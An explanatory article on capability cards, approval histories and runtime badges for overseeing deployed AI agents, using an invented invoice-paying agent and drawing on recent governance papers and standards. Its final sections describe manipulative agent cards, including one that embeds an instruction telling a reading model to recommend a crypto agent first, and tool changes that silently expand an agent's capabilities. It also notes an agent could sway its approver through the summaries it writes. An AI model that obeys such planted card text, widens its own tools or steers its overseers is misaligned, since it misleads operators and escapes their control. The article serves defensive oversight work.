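# Capability cards, approval histories and runtime badges for deployed AI agents

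## What an operator needs to know about an agent's authority

Capability cards, approval histories and runtime badges help people supervise work they have handed over to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by acting through other software, with limited step-by-step instruction. A capability card is a structured document that sets out an agent's identity, abilities and limits and names the people responsible for it. An approval history records each action that the agent's software referred to a person for a decision, along with the decision, who made it and the outcome. A runtime badge shows the agent's current state, such as "paused" or "waiting for approval", on a screen or in a form that other software can read.

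### How an agent acts, and who stands behind it

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a goal, a list of tools and the results of earlier steps. To send an email or make a payment, for example, the model writes a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. The scaffolding sends the request to the outside program, using whatever login or key the agent holds, and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. This loop runs until the task ends or something interrupts it.

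An enforcement point is software between the model and its tools that can block a call regardless of what the model has produced. Without one, the only hard limits on the agent are the permissions of its logins and the limits set by the services it reaches.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) gives workable definitions of the parties involved. Developers build the system, and they include both the firm that trained the model and whoever wrote the scaffolding. The deployer runs the system and serves it to users. Microsoft, for instance, deploys OpenAI's systems in its own products but did not develop GPT-4. The user gives the agent instructions. Supervision requires an additional role, the operator, who watches over a running agent and can approve, correct or stop it.

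The operator of a consumer product is often its user. Companies tend to divide the operator's work among several roles. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes a deployment owner who is accountable for the agent's results, risk and legal staff who approve the delegation, and human supervisors who step in when the agent reaches a boundary.

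### An agent that pays invoices

For example, a company might run an agent that reads its purchasing inbox and pays invoices. The agent may pay suppliers on the company's list up to 500 euros without approval. It needs the finance manager's approval to pay more than that or to pay into a new bank account. It may never edit supplier records. The company is the deployer, the finance manager is the operator, and the purchasing staff who forward invoices to the agent are its users.

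Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes a fairly similar real product, an agent that monitors mailboxes for supplier invoices, analyses them and shows drafts to "agent supervisors" for review. According to Microsoft, the agent stops and requests help when it cannot identify a supplier, and it needs a person's approval before it creates a new supplier record. It also acts under its own user identity, so the audit trail attributes its actions to the agent rather than to an employee. The invented agent can pay small invoices, whereas Microsoft's drafts them, but it cannot create or change supplier records even with approval.

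### Capability, role and authority

An agent's capability is what it can technically do with its model, tools and logins. Its role is the job someone has assigned to it, usually in written instructions. Its authority is what someone entitled to give permission has allowed it to do. These three can differ more easily than one might expect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives the clearest account of how.

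An agent instructed to act as a research analyst may run on a general-purpose model and be able to construct a valid broker order, yet have no authority to place one. Telling the model that it is an analyst may influence what it proposes, but it does not stop an order from reaching the broker. The firm needs an enforcement point to block such orders.

Suppose the invoice agent's login lets it change supplier records as well as look them up. When an invoice arrives with new bank details, the agent can update the record. Its role arguably even suggests doing so, because the next payment would then go through more smoothly, but the agent still has no authority to make the change. An operator who had read only the list of tools would overestimate what the agent may do, and one who had read only the job description would have to guess.

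*Artificial Id* (2026) recommends giving an agent credentials that express its own authority, rather than ones that inherit every permission of the person it represents. An invoice agent using the finance manager's login would have all of the manager's access. Narrower credentials bring an agent's capability closer to its authority but cannot close the gap completely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may also influence the person who holds the decision right. The invoice agent cannot approve a payment of 2,000 euros, but it may well write the summary that the manager reads before approving one.

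*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) counts an agent's roles, such as orchestrator, judge or administrator, as part of its authority, and classes its reasoning skills separately as competencies. Shajari disagrees only in part, accepting that a role can contribute to authorisation where the control system represents and enforces it. Calling an agent an "administrator" in its prompt therefore gives it no authority unless the access system also assigns it that role.

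An agent's authority also has limits, which together define its scope. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may deal in one class of asset but not another, commit its owner to obligations of up to $10,000, and operate in only one market, all until a set date. It proposes putting such limits in a public registry, so that a transaction outside them fails, much like a card payment above the cardholder's limit. A business that deals with a human agent, by contrast, often has to rely on facts it cannot see, such as what the board authorised or what someone told the agent in private.

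Compared with that example, the invoice agent's scope is incomplete. It covers the resource (listed suppliers), the operation (paying, never editing) and the amount, but it has no end date. The rules also don't cover an invoice from a supplier who is not on the list. In such cases, Shajari's model denies by default any consequential action that nobody has expressly permitted. A company could instead send these invoices to the finance manager. Either rule works, provided the operator knows which one applies.

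A company can leave many of the limits on a human clerk's authority unwritten, because an employee who is able and formally permitted to do something may still hold back if it looks wrong in the circumstances or a colleague ought to see it first. Shajari argues that organisations cannot count on agents for this restraint, and that professional duty and fear for one's career have no straightforward equivalent in software. The World Economic Forum compares bringing in an agent to taking on a new employee, but says the likeness is only structural.

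An operator also cannot infer an agent's authority from the kind of work it does. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), several safety-critical organisations limited AI to completing code inside components that people had defined. Another let agents help write requirements, code and tests, and analyse legal documents, with people mostly overseeing the work. Authority also varied within organisations. One used autonomous agents to reverse-engineer and modernise old software but left high-stakes architecture decisions to people. These are interviewees' accounts of their own workplaces, so they show the range of arrangements but not how common each one is.

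### Three questions for the finance manager

The person supervising the invoice agent needs to know what the agent may do, who allowed a given action, and what the agent is doing now.

| The operator's question | The record that should answer it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| What may this agent do? | Capability card | Pays listed suppliers up to 500 euros unaided; never edits supplier records |
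| Who allowed this action? | Approval history | The finance manager approved a payment of 1,200 euros on Tuesday |
| What is it doing now? | Runtime badge | Waiting for approval of a payment to a new bank account |

Operators need the other records even when an agent has a good capability card. In Shajari's trading example, an agent has standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. It proposes an $8,000 order, but the firm's policy also requires compliance staff to clear this particular order. The order is on hold until they clear it, and is refused if they then withdraw the clearance. The agent's standing permission stays the same throughout, so a card that lists it would be accurate but would not show whether this order may go ahead.

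An action can be traced to the person who allowed it even when nobody approved that particular action. If the invoice agent pays 480 euros, the finance manager never sees a request because a standing rule with a 500-euro limit permits the payment. Whoever set that limit allowed the payment. The World Economic Forum accordingly wants a named owner for granting and expanding an agent's authority, and another for supervising its consequential actions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of a mandate as a record that the principal (the person on whose behalf the agent acts) creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke.

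Authority is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, the second agent may do only what both it and the agent that called it are permitted to do. If the invoice agent, which may pay up to 500 euros unaided, hands a payment to a banking agent that may transfer up to 10,000 euros, the unaided limit for that payment is still 500 euros.

Operators need a badge because an agent's permissions can go out of date. Shajari recounts a case from the 2026 list of agent security risks by OWASP, a software-security organisation. A procurement agent gets authorisation for a purchase. The user's spending limit is then lowered, but the purchase still goes through on the earlier authorisation. Both the permission and the approval were genuine when given. OWASP recommends rechecking authorisation at each action and giving permissions that expire.

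Shajari's own model treats authority as something with a value at each moment. The principal declares a ceiling, *A*, and the agent's effective authority at time *t* must stay within it:

*A*_eff(*t*) ⪯ *A*

The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect than". A severe market disruption might reduce a trading agent's authority from trading by itself to making recommendations, even though its model, tools and credentials are unchanged. A request can then go forward for execution only if it is currently permitted and can practically be carried out. The invoice agent may have permission to pay 480 euros while the bank's system is down, and a working bank connection doesn't give it permission to pay. Shajari tested parts of the model with a prototype placed in front of a simulated broker, so the evidence covers only one program in one field, but the distinctions don't depend on that evidence.

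A runtime badge shows the operator only what software has recorded about the agent's internal state, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* notes that this record can differ from the true state. For example, a badge can read "paused" while a payment the agent has already sent is still in transit.

### The 2024 proposal for visibility

"Visibility into AI Agents" (Chan et al., FAccT 2024) brought several of these ideas together. Chan and colleagues were concerned that agents take people out of the loop and can perform several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. They argued that governing agents therefore requires visibility, which they defined as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. They distinguished this from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. A finance manager, for example, can have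 full visibility of a payment without knowing what happened inside the model.

"Visibility into AI Agents" assesses three kinds of measure. One is an agent identifier, which indicates that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. It might be a watermark on an image or a header on a request to a service. The identifier can have an agent card attached, with information about the underlying system, the particular agent and the parties behind it. Agent cards were inspired by earlier documents for AI systems, such as model cards and datasheets for datasets. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier on the transactions to a card, and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

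In real-time monitoring, software flags problems as they occur, usually without a person watching. It suits clear rules, such as limits on tools or caps on usage, because each check must be immediate. One possible response is to pause the agent until the deployer can verify that the user approved the action, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Activity logs record selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what happened and whose choices led to it.

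The capability card is based directly on this agent card. The other two records have less direct precedents. An approval history is like a small part of an activity log, with the human decision added. A runtime badge covers the present, as monitoring does, but monitoring is meant to catch bad behaviour, and a badge must also show an operator ordinary states. Chan and colleagues had mainly regulators, service providers and the public in mind, whereas these records are for operators such as the finance manager, who must decide whether to press "approve".

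The paper called for more study of the measures, rather than immediate adoption, and of ways to reduce their harms, including the loss of privacy from detailed logs. It also warned that visibility is "not by itself sufficient", because people harmed by an agent may understand exactly what it did but have no power to intervene. A finance manager who can watch a wrong payment go out but cannot stop the agent is in much the same position.

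### Names that do not line up

"Capability card", "approval history" and "runtime badge" are descriptive labels, and no single standard defines all three. "Card" is especially ambiguous. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable document that accompanies an agent and sets rules for what the agent must and must not do. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the documentation for one piece of agent software, uses "card" for what an operator sees when a single tool call needs a decision. The World Economic Forum treats agent cards as technical documentation and says existing ones do not record an agent's level of authority for a specific use. It proposes recording this in a separate document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which it describes as an early contribution towards a standard.

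"Capability" is more confusing, because in computer security the word can mean a permission. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a capability specifies a resource, an allowed operation, limits on values, an expiry date, whether the holder may pass it on, and any approval required. In this sense, the invoice agent has no capability to edit supplier records, even if its login would let it.

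Standards bodies are still working on agent identity and authorisation. Shajari cites a 2026 concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that treats them as an emerging problem, along with several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at an IETF meeting were still discussing the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. She adds that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether the request should be granted. An "agent card" can therefore identify an agent correctly but leave out its authority, and an operator can only tell by checking the card's fields.

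## What a capability card contains

A capability card can serve three purposes. It can describe an agent to people, such as an auditor or a manager deciding whether to use it. It can advertise the agent to other software that needs an agent for a task. Or it can state what the organisation allows the agent to do, for an operator to read or an enforcement point to apply.

One document rarely does all three, mostly because the readers need different things. A supplier's program that sends bills to the invoice agent needs a network address and a way to log in. The finance manager instead needs to know that the agent must ask before it pays more than 500 euros. An auditor would probably want test results as well.

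### Describing an agent to people

The 2024 agent card from Chan and colleagues is mainly descriptive. It has entries on the underlying system, the particular agent and the parties involved. The details of the particular agent matter because two agents that share an underlying system can have different tools, and different prompts can make them behave differently. Suppose the company runs its invoice agent and a travel-booking agent on the same model. Their entries on the underlying system would be identical, and only the entries on the particular agent could show which one can access the bank.

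The entries on the parties help outsiders, who see little of an agent's work. A deployer can generally access everything its agent produces, but a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. The bank, for example, sees the invoice agent's payment request but not the invoice behind it. If the payment looks wrong, a card attached to the request would at least give the bank someone to call.

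In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) studied what people who govern agents inside companies said they needed. They interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance.

Almost all the practitioners interviewed agreed that a company first needs a list of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex." Low-code tools let staff build agents without programming, and some companies had ended up with thousands of agents that nobody monitored.

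An agent card would then give the details of each agent on the list. The interviewees' card has these fields:

- the owner or deployer, and the developer
- a risk assessment
- the tools and other agents it interacts with
- its inputs and outputs
- its direct abilities and expected behaviour
- its autonomy level, which is task-level, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous
- evidence of least privilege

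The autonomy level helps a company decide how much oversight an agent should get. Least privilege is the security principle that an account should have only the access its task requires. Interviewees worried about it because agents usually run with the access of whoever created them. One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, said that if someone with access to patients' health information builds an agent and shares it with a colleague without that access, the colleague can reach the information through the agent. To give evidence of least privilege, a company would compare the agent's permissions with what its task needs. The invoice agent would fail that comparison because its login can change supplier records, which its task doesn't require.

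A capability card covers an agent's direct connections. The interviewees asked for a separate map, called a dependency graph, to cover indirect connections, in which the company's agent calls a second agent that calls an outside tool.

The study is weak evidence for including any particular field on a card. The list came from the ten interviews, and Elsayed and Jones don't report how many people asked for each item. Both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they credit the company's experts with informing the findings. The much larger survey covered broader safeguards, and the paper reports no question in it about cards. Of the executives surveyed, 80.2% rated automatic blocking of agents that violate policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails that way. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, Elsayed and Jones give only the share who chose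 the top rating (40%), so that figure can't be compared with the other two.

The interviewees' list also has no fields for spending limits, who approves an action or when a permission ends, all of which the finance manager needs.

### Advertising an agent to other software

Programs are the main readers of the Agent Card in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets one agent hand a task to another. Google released A2A in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts the protocol and describes version 1.0 (March 2026) as the first stable specification.

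*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide for developers, explains how software finds a card. The agent's publisher puts a file called agent-card.json, written in the plain-text data format JSON, at a fixed place on its web domain. A program that knows the domain fetches the file and sends its task using the first listed connection method it supports. The program can also get the card from a registry or from its own settings.

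Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the card's 14 fields. Eight are compulsory:

- name
- description
- version
- supported interfaces, meaning the addresses and connection methods, in order of preference
- capabilities
- default input types, such as text
- default output types
- skills

The other six are the provider, a link to documentation, a link to an icon, security schemes, security requirements and signatures.

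An operator could easily misread several of these fields. "Capabilities" covers features of the connection, such as whether the agent can send partial results as it works or notify the caller when a task changes state. It does not show whether the agent can take actions such as moving money.

"Skills" is closer to the ordinary meaning of capability. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, and may have example requests. The invoice agent could have a skill named "pay invoice", with the tags "payments" and "suppliers". Google Cloud calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and says they represent behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. The company could mention the 500-euro limit in the description, but only as ordinary prose, which programs are not required to interpret. Ghumare notes that A2A doesn't define what skills mean, so developers have to match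 tasks to agents with a model or their own routing table.

The security fields describe how a caller gets access to the agent. A security scheme is a method of proving identity, such as an API key (a secret code that identifies the calling program), a certificate or a login through the OAuth standard. The security requirements specify which of these methods the caller must use and which permissions it must hold. In OAuth, these permissions are called "scopes", which are easily confused with the scope of the agent's own authority. For example, a supplier's program might need a scope for submitting invoices before the invoice agent will accept anything from it, but the supplier would not learn from this what the invoice agent can do at the bank.

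The optional signature lets a reader check that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. The publisher's software puts the card's entries in a fixed order, normalises the spacing, and signs the result with a private key. The reader's software formats the card the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed an entry, but passing it does not establish that the entries are true.

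An agent can also offer an extended card to callers who have logged in. The extended card has the same 14 fields, so it can contain more skills or longer descriptions but no new kinds of entry. A2A allows extensions to the protocol, and a company could presumably define one for spending limits, but only software that supports the extension would use it.

A2A cards deliberately have no fields for tools or permissions. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so the caller can't see its tools, memory, model or plan. Storyteq, a software company whose agents publish cards under an earlier version of the protocol, warns developers, "Do not expect fields for tools, permissions, or model selection in the card." It controls each agent's access to tools separately, through a key. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a cut-down version for one of Google's own products, includes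 only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills.

Public A2A cards are still rare. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards. Such a search misses cards on companies' internal networks, so it doesn't measure total use. According to Ghumare, more than 150 organisations support the protocol, but an organisation can do so without publishing an agent.

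### Stating what an agent may do

Mavračić designed Policy Cards to set binding rules for how a system is used, since descriptive documents only explain how developers built and tested it. A Policy Card is a JSON file with ten sections. The first few identify the card, the deployment it covers and the laws or company policies that apply. The controls and obligations sections contain the rules. The sections on monitoring and performance thresholds specify what the company must record and which results count as failures. The rest cover changes to the card, links to standards such as the EU AI Act, and references to other documents.

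Each rule in the controls section has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. The effect must be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation". The ban on editing supplier records would become a rule with the invoice agent as subject, "edit" as action, supplier records as resource, a condition that always holds, and "deny" as effect. A rule can also list the evidence that the agent's software must keep when the rule applies.

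Rules can have exceptions. Each exception states who approved it, why, and how long it is valid, such as 30 days. If the finance manager wanted the invoice agent to pay up to 800 euros without approval during a busy month, the card could record this as an exception that expires automatically, so nobody would have to remember to restore the old limit.

Obligations are actions that must always happen under given conditions. For instance, the company could require the invoice agent to notify the finance manager whenever an invoice contains new bank details. The card links the obligation to an evidence field, so an auditor can look for proof that the notification was sent.

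A program called a validator checks each card for gaps and contradictions. It rejects any rule whose effect is not one of the three permitted, and any card whose end date is before its start date. It also checks that the card requires the company to record the evidence its rules depend on. The validator examines only the card itself, so a valid card can still describe an agent wrongly.

The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the World Economic Forum published in May 2026, is a form that people fill in to authorise one agent system for one workflow. A company that also wanted its invoice agent to reimburse staff expenses would need a second profile, even though the software would be the same. When several agents work together, a single profile covers the group and specifies each agent's role and tools.

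| Section of the profile | What it records | Who mainly completes it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's mission, its boundaries and a named owner | Deployment owner |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data, jurisdictions | Deployer, with IT and data staff |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with approvers | Deployment owner, with risk and compliance staff |
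| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical control behind each limit | Engineers |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests required before release, and before any wider authority | Deployer, with developers and subject experts |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live monitoring, failures, versions | Operations staff |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates, events that force a review | Governance and risk staff |

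Section C matters most to an operator. It includes a register of consequential events, which are actions or outputs with significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects. For each event, the register lists why it is consequential, whether it is reversible, what check it must pass, who approves it and how to escalate it. In the invoice agent's register, a payment into a new bank account would probably count as hard to reverse, with the finance manager as approver. The World Economic Forum accepts that people can't examine everything when an agent does a lot of work, so some checks can be automatic rules.

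The deployment owner and the risk owner approve sections A to E of the profile as a draft before engineers build the controls. The agent can go live once the controls work, the test results meet their thresholds and the required people have signed. To raise the invoice agent's limit from 500 to 1,000 euros later, the company would need new test evidence and new signatures.

The Forum sets no standard interval between reviews, so each organisation chooses its own. The organisation must also review the profile after incidents, when the agent's behaviour drifts, or when its scope, context, tools, authority or risk rating changes. If the organisation retires the agent, the profile should record that someone revoked its authority and took over its tasks.

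The profile includes a technical agent card from the developers, so it describes an agent as well as authorising it. It doesn't advertise the agent to other software, although the Forum hopes the profile will eventually be machine-readable. The Forum developed the profile from working group meetings, workshops and interviews, and does not report a trial.

### What each design leaves out

The table compares the four designs by the information an operator might look for. For the 2024 agent card, it shows which heading each piece of information could go under.

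| Information | 2024 agent card | Agent2Agent card | Policy Card | World Economic Forum profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Parties involved | Provider's name and web page (optional) | Required | Named deployment owner and risk owner |
| Purpose | Particular agent | Description and skills | Application covered | Mission, with tasks in and out of scope |
| Tools | Particular agent | None | Only as resources named in rules | Systems and tools the agent can reach |
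| Permissions | Particular agent | Only those a caller needs | Allow, deny and escalate rules | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions |
| Limits | No separate heading | None | Conditions within rules | Limits on authority, possibly with spending caps |
| Approval conditions | No separate heading | None | Rules that require escalation | A check and an approver for each consequential event |
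| Expiry | No separate heading | None | End date possible; exceptions must expire | Review dates and triggers |
| Evaluation results | Underlying system | None | Thresholds, and links to other documents | Test evidence for release |

A finance manager deciding on a 1,200-euro payment by an agent needs the permissions, the limits, the approval conditions and the expiry date. The Agent2Agent card has none of these, so operators who are given only that card learn little more than how to contact the agent. A Policy Card can supply all four. It has no tool inventory or test results, but these matter more to whoever grants or extends the agent's authority than to the finance manager.

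The Forum's profile has the widest coverage, but its main drawback for operators is its length. Several departments contribute to its seven sections, and a finance manager with a payment waiting is unlikely to read them all. A company using the profile would probably want to give operators a one-page extract, mainly from sections A, C and G.

Expiry is the weakest entry across the four designs, and none clearly requires an end date for the agent's authority as a whole. The abridged Policy Card schema that Mavračić prints requires a name, a version, an owner and a creation date, but the end date is optional. The World Economic Forum asks for time limits on an agent's access to tools, but relies on reviews for the authorisation itself. A review is a weaker safeguard than an expiry date because the agent keeps its authority if everyone forgets the review, whereas a forgotten expiry date still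 stops the agent, provided an enforcement point checks the date.

### Replacing "handles payments" with a rule someone can test

A card can have all the right fields and still be useless if the entries are vague. "Handles payments" may be an adequate name for a skill on an Agent2Agent card, where another program only needs a rough description of what the agent is for. But it is too vague to state what the invoice agent is authorized to do, because it covers almost anything the agent might do with money, and nobody could show that a particular payment broke the rule.

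A testable entry has five parts:

- **Operation:** pay an invoice
- **Resource:** the bank account on record for a supplier on the company's list
- **Limit:** 500 euros per invoice, including tax
- **Expiry:** 31 March 2027
- **Approver:** nobody up to the limit; the finance manager above it

Anyone can apply the entry to particular cases. The agent can pay an invoice for 480 euros into the recorded account by itself, but it has to ask about one for 500.01 euros. On 1 April 2027 it can't pay either. An engineer could write these cases as automatic tests and run them before release, and the finance manager could check a past payment against the same entry without technical knowledge.

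Writing the entry this precisely also exposes decisions the company may not have noticed it had to make. "Up to 500 euros" doesn't specify whether the limit includes tax or whether it applies to each invoice or each payment. If it applies to each payment, an agent could pay a 900-euro invoice in two halves without asking anyone.

### The invoice agent's card

The card below is for the finance manager and anyone who later checks the agent's work. The agent, company, dates and test results are invented.

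| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, card version 1.0 |
| Purpose | Read supplier invoices that arrive in the purchasing inbox, and pay them |
| Outside its purpose | Staff expenses, refunds, price negotiations |
| Deployment owner | Head of purchasing, accountable for the agent's results |
| Authority granted by | Finance director, 1 October 2026 |
| Operator | Finance manager; the deputy finance manager during absences |
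| Autonomy level | Semi-autonomous: pays small invoices by itself and asks about the rest |
| Model and software | The versions that passed the tests below; no automatic upgrades |
| Tools | Purchasing inbox (read), supplier list (look up), bank service (create payments), messages to the finance manager (send) |
| Login | The agent's own account. This can also edit supplier records, which the task does not require. IT will remove that access by 31 October 2026; until then an enforcement point blocks all edits |
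| May do without approval | Pay an invoice of up to 500 euros, including tax, from a listed supplier into the bank account on record |
| Daily limit | 5,000 euros of payments without approval; beyond that, every payment needs the finance manager's approval |
| Must ask first | Pay a listed supplier more than 500 euros, or pay into a bank account that is not on record. The finance manager approves each payment separately |
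| Must never do | Create, edit or delete supplier records; ask another agent to make a payment that it may not make itself |
| Anything not covered above | Take no action. Invoices from unlisted suppliers go to the finance manager, who deals with them by hand |
| Valid | 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2027; no payments after that without a new card |
| Earlier review | After any change of model, tool or limit, and after any payment to the wrong account |
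| Test results | September 2026, 200 test invoices in a copy of the payment system: no payment broke these rules; the agent wrongly held back four valid invoices |
| Records kept | Every payment, with the rule or approval that allowed it |
| How to stop it | The finance manager or the IT duty officer can pause the agent and cancel its login |

Some of these entries go beyond the company's original rules. A limit per invoice doesn't restrict the total, so an agent that misread its inbox could make fifty payments of 490 euros in a morning without breaking it. The daily limit caps that loss at 5,000 euros. The World Economic Forum suggests spending caps because an agent caught in a loop can also run up large bills for its own computing.

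The second half of the login entry describes a fault that an operator could not guess from the rest of the card, so it is needed even though the company might prefer to leave it out. If the enforcement point failed, the finance manager would need to know that the agent could alter supplier records, because a fraudulent payment to a changed bank account would look routine.

Two of the entries also interact. If the finance manager approves a payment to a supplier's new bank account, the agent is still not allowed to add the account to the supplier's record, so it will ask again about each new invoice until a person updates the record. Some operators would find this tedious, but it leaves the lasting change to a person.

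If the company also wanted suppliers' agents to submit invoices directly, it would publish a separate Agent2Agent card with an address, a login method and a skill such as "submit an invoice". This card should leave out the 500-euro limit, because a fraudster who knew it could send invoices for 499 euros.

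## Whether a capability card matches the agent

When the finance manager relies on the invoice agent's card, she assumes that the company issued it, that its entries were correct when it was issued, that nothing has changed since, and that software will enforce it. A card can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

| Property | Meaning | How it can hold while the next one fails |
|---|---|---|
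| Authentic | The card comes from its stated publisher, and nobody has altered it | The company did publish the card, but someone typed a limit of 5,000 euros instead of 500 |
| Accurate | The entries were right when the company wrote them | The tool list was right on 1 October, but IT connected a staff-expenses tool on 20 October |
| Current | The entries are still right | The 500-euro limit still applies, but no software checks amounts, so the agent can pay 700 |
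| Enforced | Software blocks whatever the card forbids | The software applies every rule, but it reads them from a forged card with a higher limit |

Accuracy also depends on the kind of entry. The tool list describes the agent, so an engineer can check it against the running software. The 500-euro limit records a decision, so that entry is accurate if the finance director set that limit. If the agent then pays 700 euros, it has exceeded the limit, but the entry is still accurate.

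### What a signature proves

A digital signature only ties a card's text to whoever holds the signing key. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, who collected the 310 public Agent2Agent cards, point out that a correctly signed card can still exaggerate an agent's skills or contain text meant to influence the software that reads it.

They consider two attackers. The first registers a new web domain and publishes a deceptive card there. A signature offers little protection, because the attacker can sign the card with their own key. The second takes over a real company's domain and replaces its card. A signature helps more here, since the attacker may not have the company's key. But signatures are optional in Agent2Agent, so the attacker could publish an unsigned card. To prevent this attack from working, the reader's software would have to know which key to expect and refuse unsigned cards. Guirao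 Aguilera and colleagues don't report how many of the 310 cards were signed.

Misleading text matters because a language model is often the first to read a card and choose which agent gets a task, with no person checking the choice. To see how common such text is, two annotators independently labelled all 310 cards as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card promoted a cryptocurrency agent, and its marketing text included an instruction to recommend that agent first.

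The annotators judged only the wording of the cards and did not run the agents. A "benign" label therefore means that nothing in the card looked manipulative. They would have given the same label to an honest-looking card with a wrong entry.

The study also tested whether language models could do this screening. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged almost half of the benign cards, which would make it hard to use without a person to review the results.

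Because real examples were scarce, the researchers also took 60 benign cards and made ten altered copies of each, one for each type of manipulation they had identified. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. One of the ten types was misleading skills, where a card advertises something different from what the agent does. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of these, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 85%, and the small open model Mistral Nemo caught 13%. Six of the nine models tested did worse on misleading skills in a second set of wholly invented cards, where GPT-5.5 caught 89% and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 69%.

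The stronger models did well, but these results concern lies that can be detected from the text, such as an inflated claim or a skill that doesn't fit the agent's purpose. A screening model can't detect a false entry that is modest and plausible. If the invoice agent's card gave a limit of 500 euros and its software allowed 5,000, nothing in the card's text would reveal the discrepancy.

### Tools that change after approval

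An accurate card can go out of date, often because the agent's tools have changed. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. When an agent connects to a program called an MCP server, it fetches the list of tools the server offers. That list can grow without anyone changing the agent's code or updating its card.

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a preprint from a Singapore company, Zhou (2026) describes an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code. When the agent adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, its certificate remains valid because nothing in it refers to the agent's tools. Zhou calls this "silent capability escalation".

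Zhou's remedy is to tie the certificate to the exact list of tools, using a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and in practice any change gives a different one. The scheme works as follows:

1. The issuer lists each tool's name, version and permissions, along with a hash of its source code.
2. Software puts the list into a standard order and computes one hash of the whole list.
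3. The issuer writes this hash into the agent's certificate, together with the model's name and version, limits on delegation, and start and end dates, and then signs the certificate.
4. When the agent asks to use a credential, such as the invoice agent's bank login, a verifier computes the hash of the tool list as it is at that moment.
5. The verifier refuses access if the two hashes differ. It also refuses if a signature is invalid, the credential is too sensitive for this agent, or someone has revoked the certificate.

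In symbols, the agent gets access at time *t* only if

*H*(*t*) = *H*_cert

where *H*(*t*) is the hash of the current tool list and *H*_cert is the hash in the certificate. The agent's conversations and memory don't enter the hash, so ordinary work leaves the certificate valid. If IT connected the staff-expenses tool on 20 October, though, the invoice agent's next payment would fail until someone with authority approved the new list. The finance manager would at least find out.

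The check takes very little time. Zhou measured about 0.005 milliseconds to hash a list of ten tools, and about 0.6 milliseconds for all the added checks and record-keeping on one tool call, which typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. Zhou also tested the system on a research assistant made of five agents, and it never blocked a legitimate call in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls. It also caught all seven attacks that Zhou staged. Two involved tools directly. In one, an agent gained a tool that was not on its list, and in the other, someone replaced a tool's code but kept its name.

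A standard login system (OAuth) and a standard activity log (OpenTelemetry) detected none of the seven attacks, although neither was designed to detect a changed tool list. The tests mostly show that the software works as Zhou intended, because Zhou chose the attacks with the defence in mind. Zhou describes nine further automated tests as checks of the algorithm rather than of resistance to real attackers.

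### What the hash misses

An issuer can hash a tool's code only if it can see the code. For closed-source tools, Zhou's scheme instead hashes the public description (the name, version and request format). Suppose the bank's "create payment" tool used to hold each payment until the next morning, and the bank changes it to pay at once. If the name, version and request format stay the same, the hash still matches, but the finance manager can no longer cancel a mistaken payment overnight. Open-source tools have a similar problem, because unchanged code may call an outside service that has changed.

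Zhou suggests catching such changes by replay, which means running the agent again on a recorded input and comparing the results. Replay is awkward for payments, since the company would presumably need a test copy of the bank's service. It also requires a model that gives much the same output each time. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly on the same prompts, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and scored how similar each model's outputs were to one another, with 1 meaning identical text. The average scores ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. With a model at the lower end, it would be hard to tell whether a different result came from a changed tool or from the model's ordinary variation.

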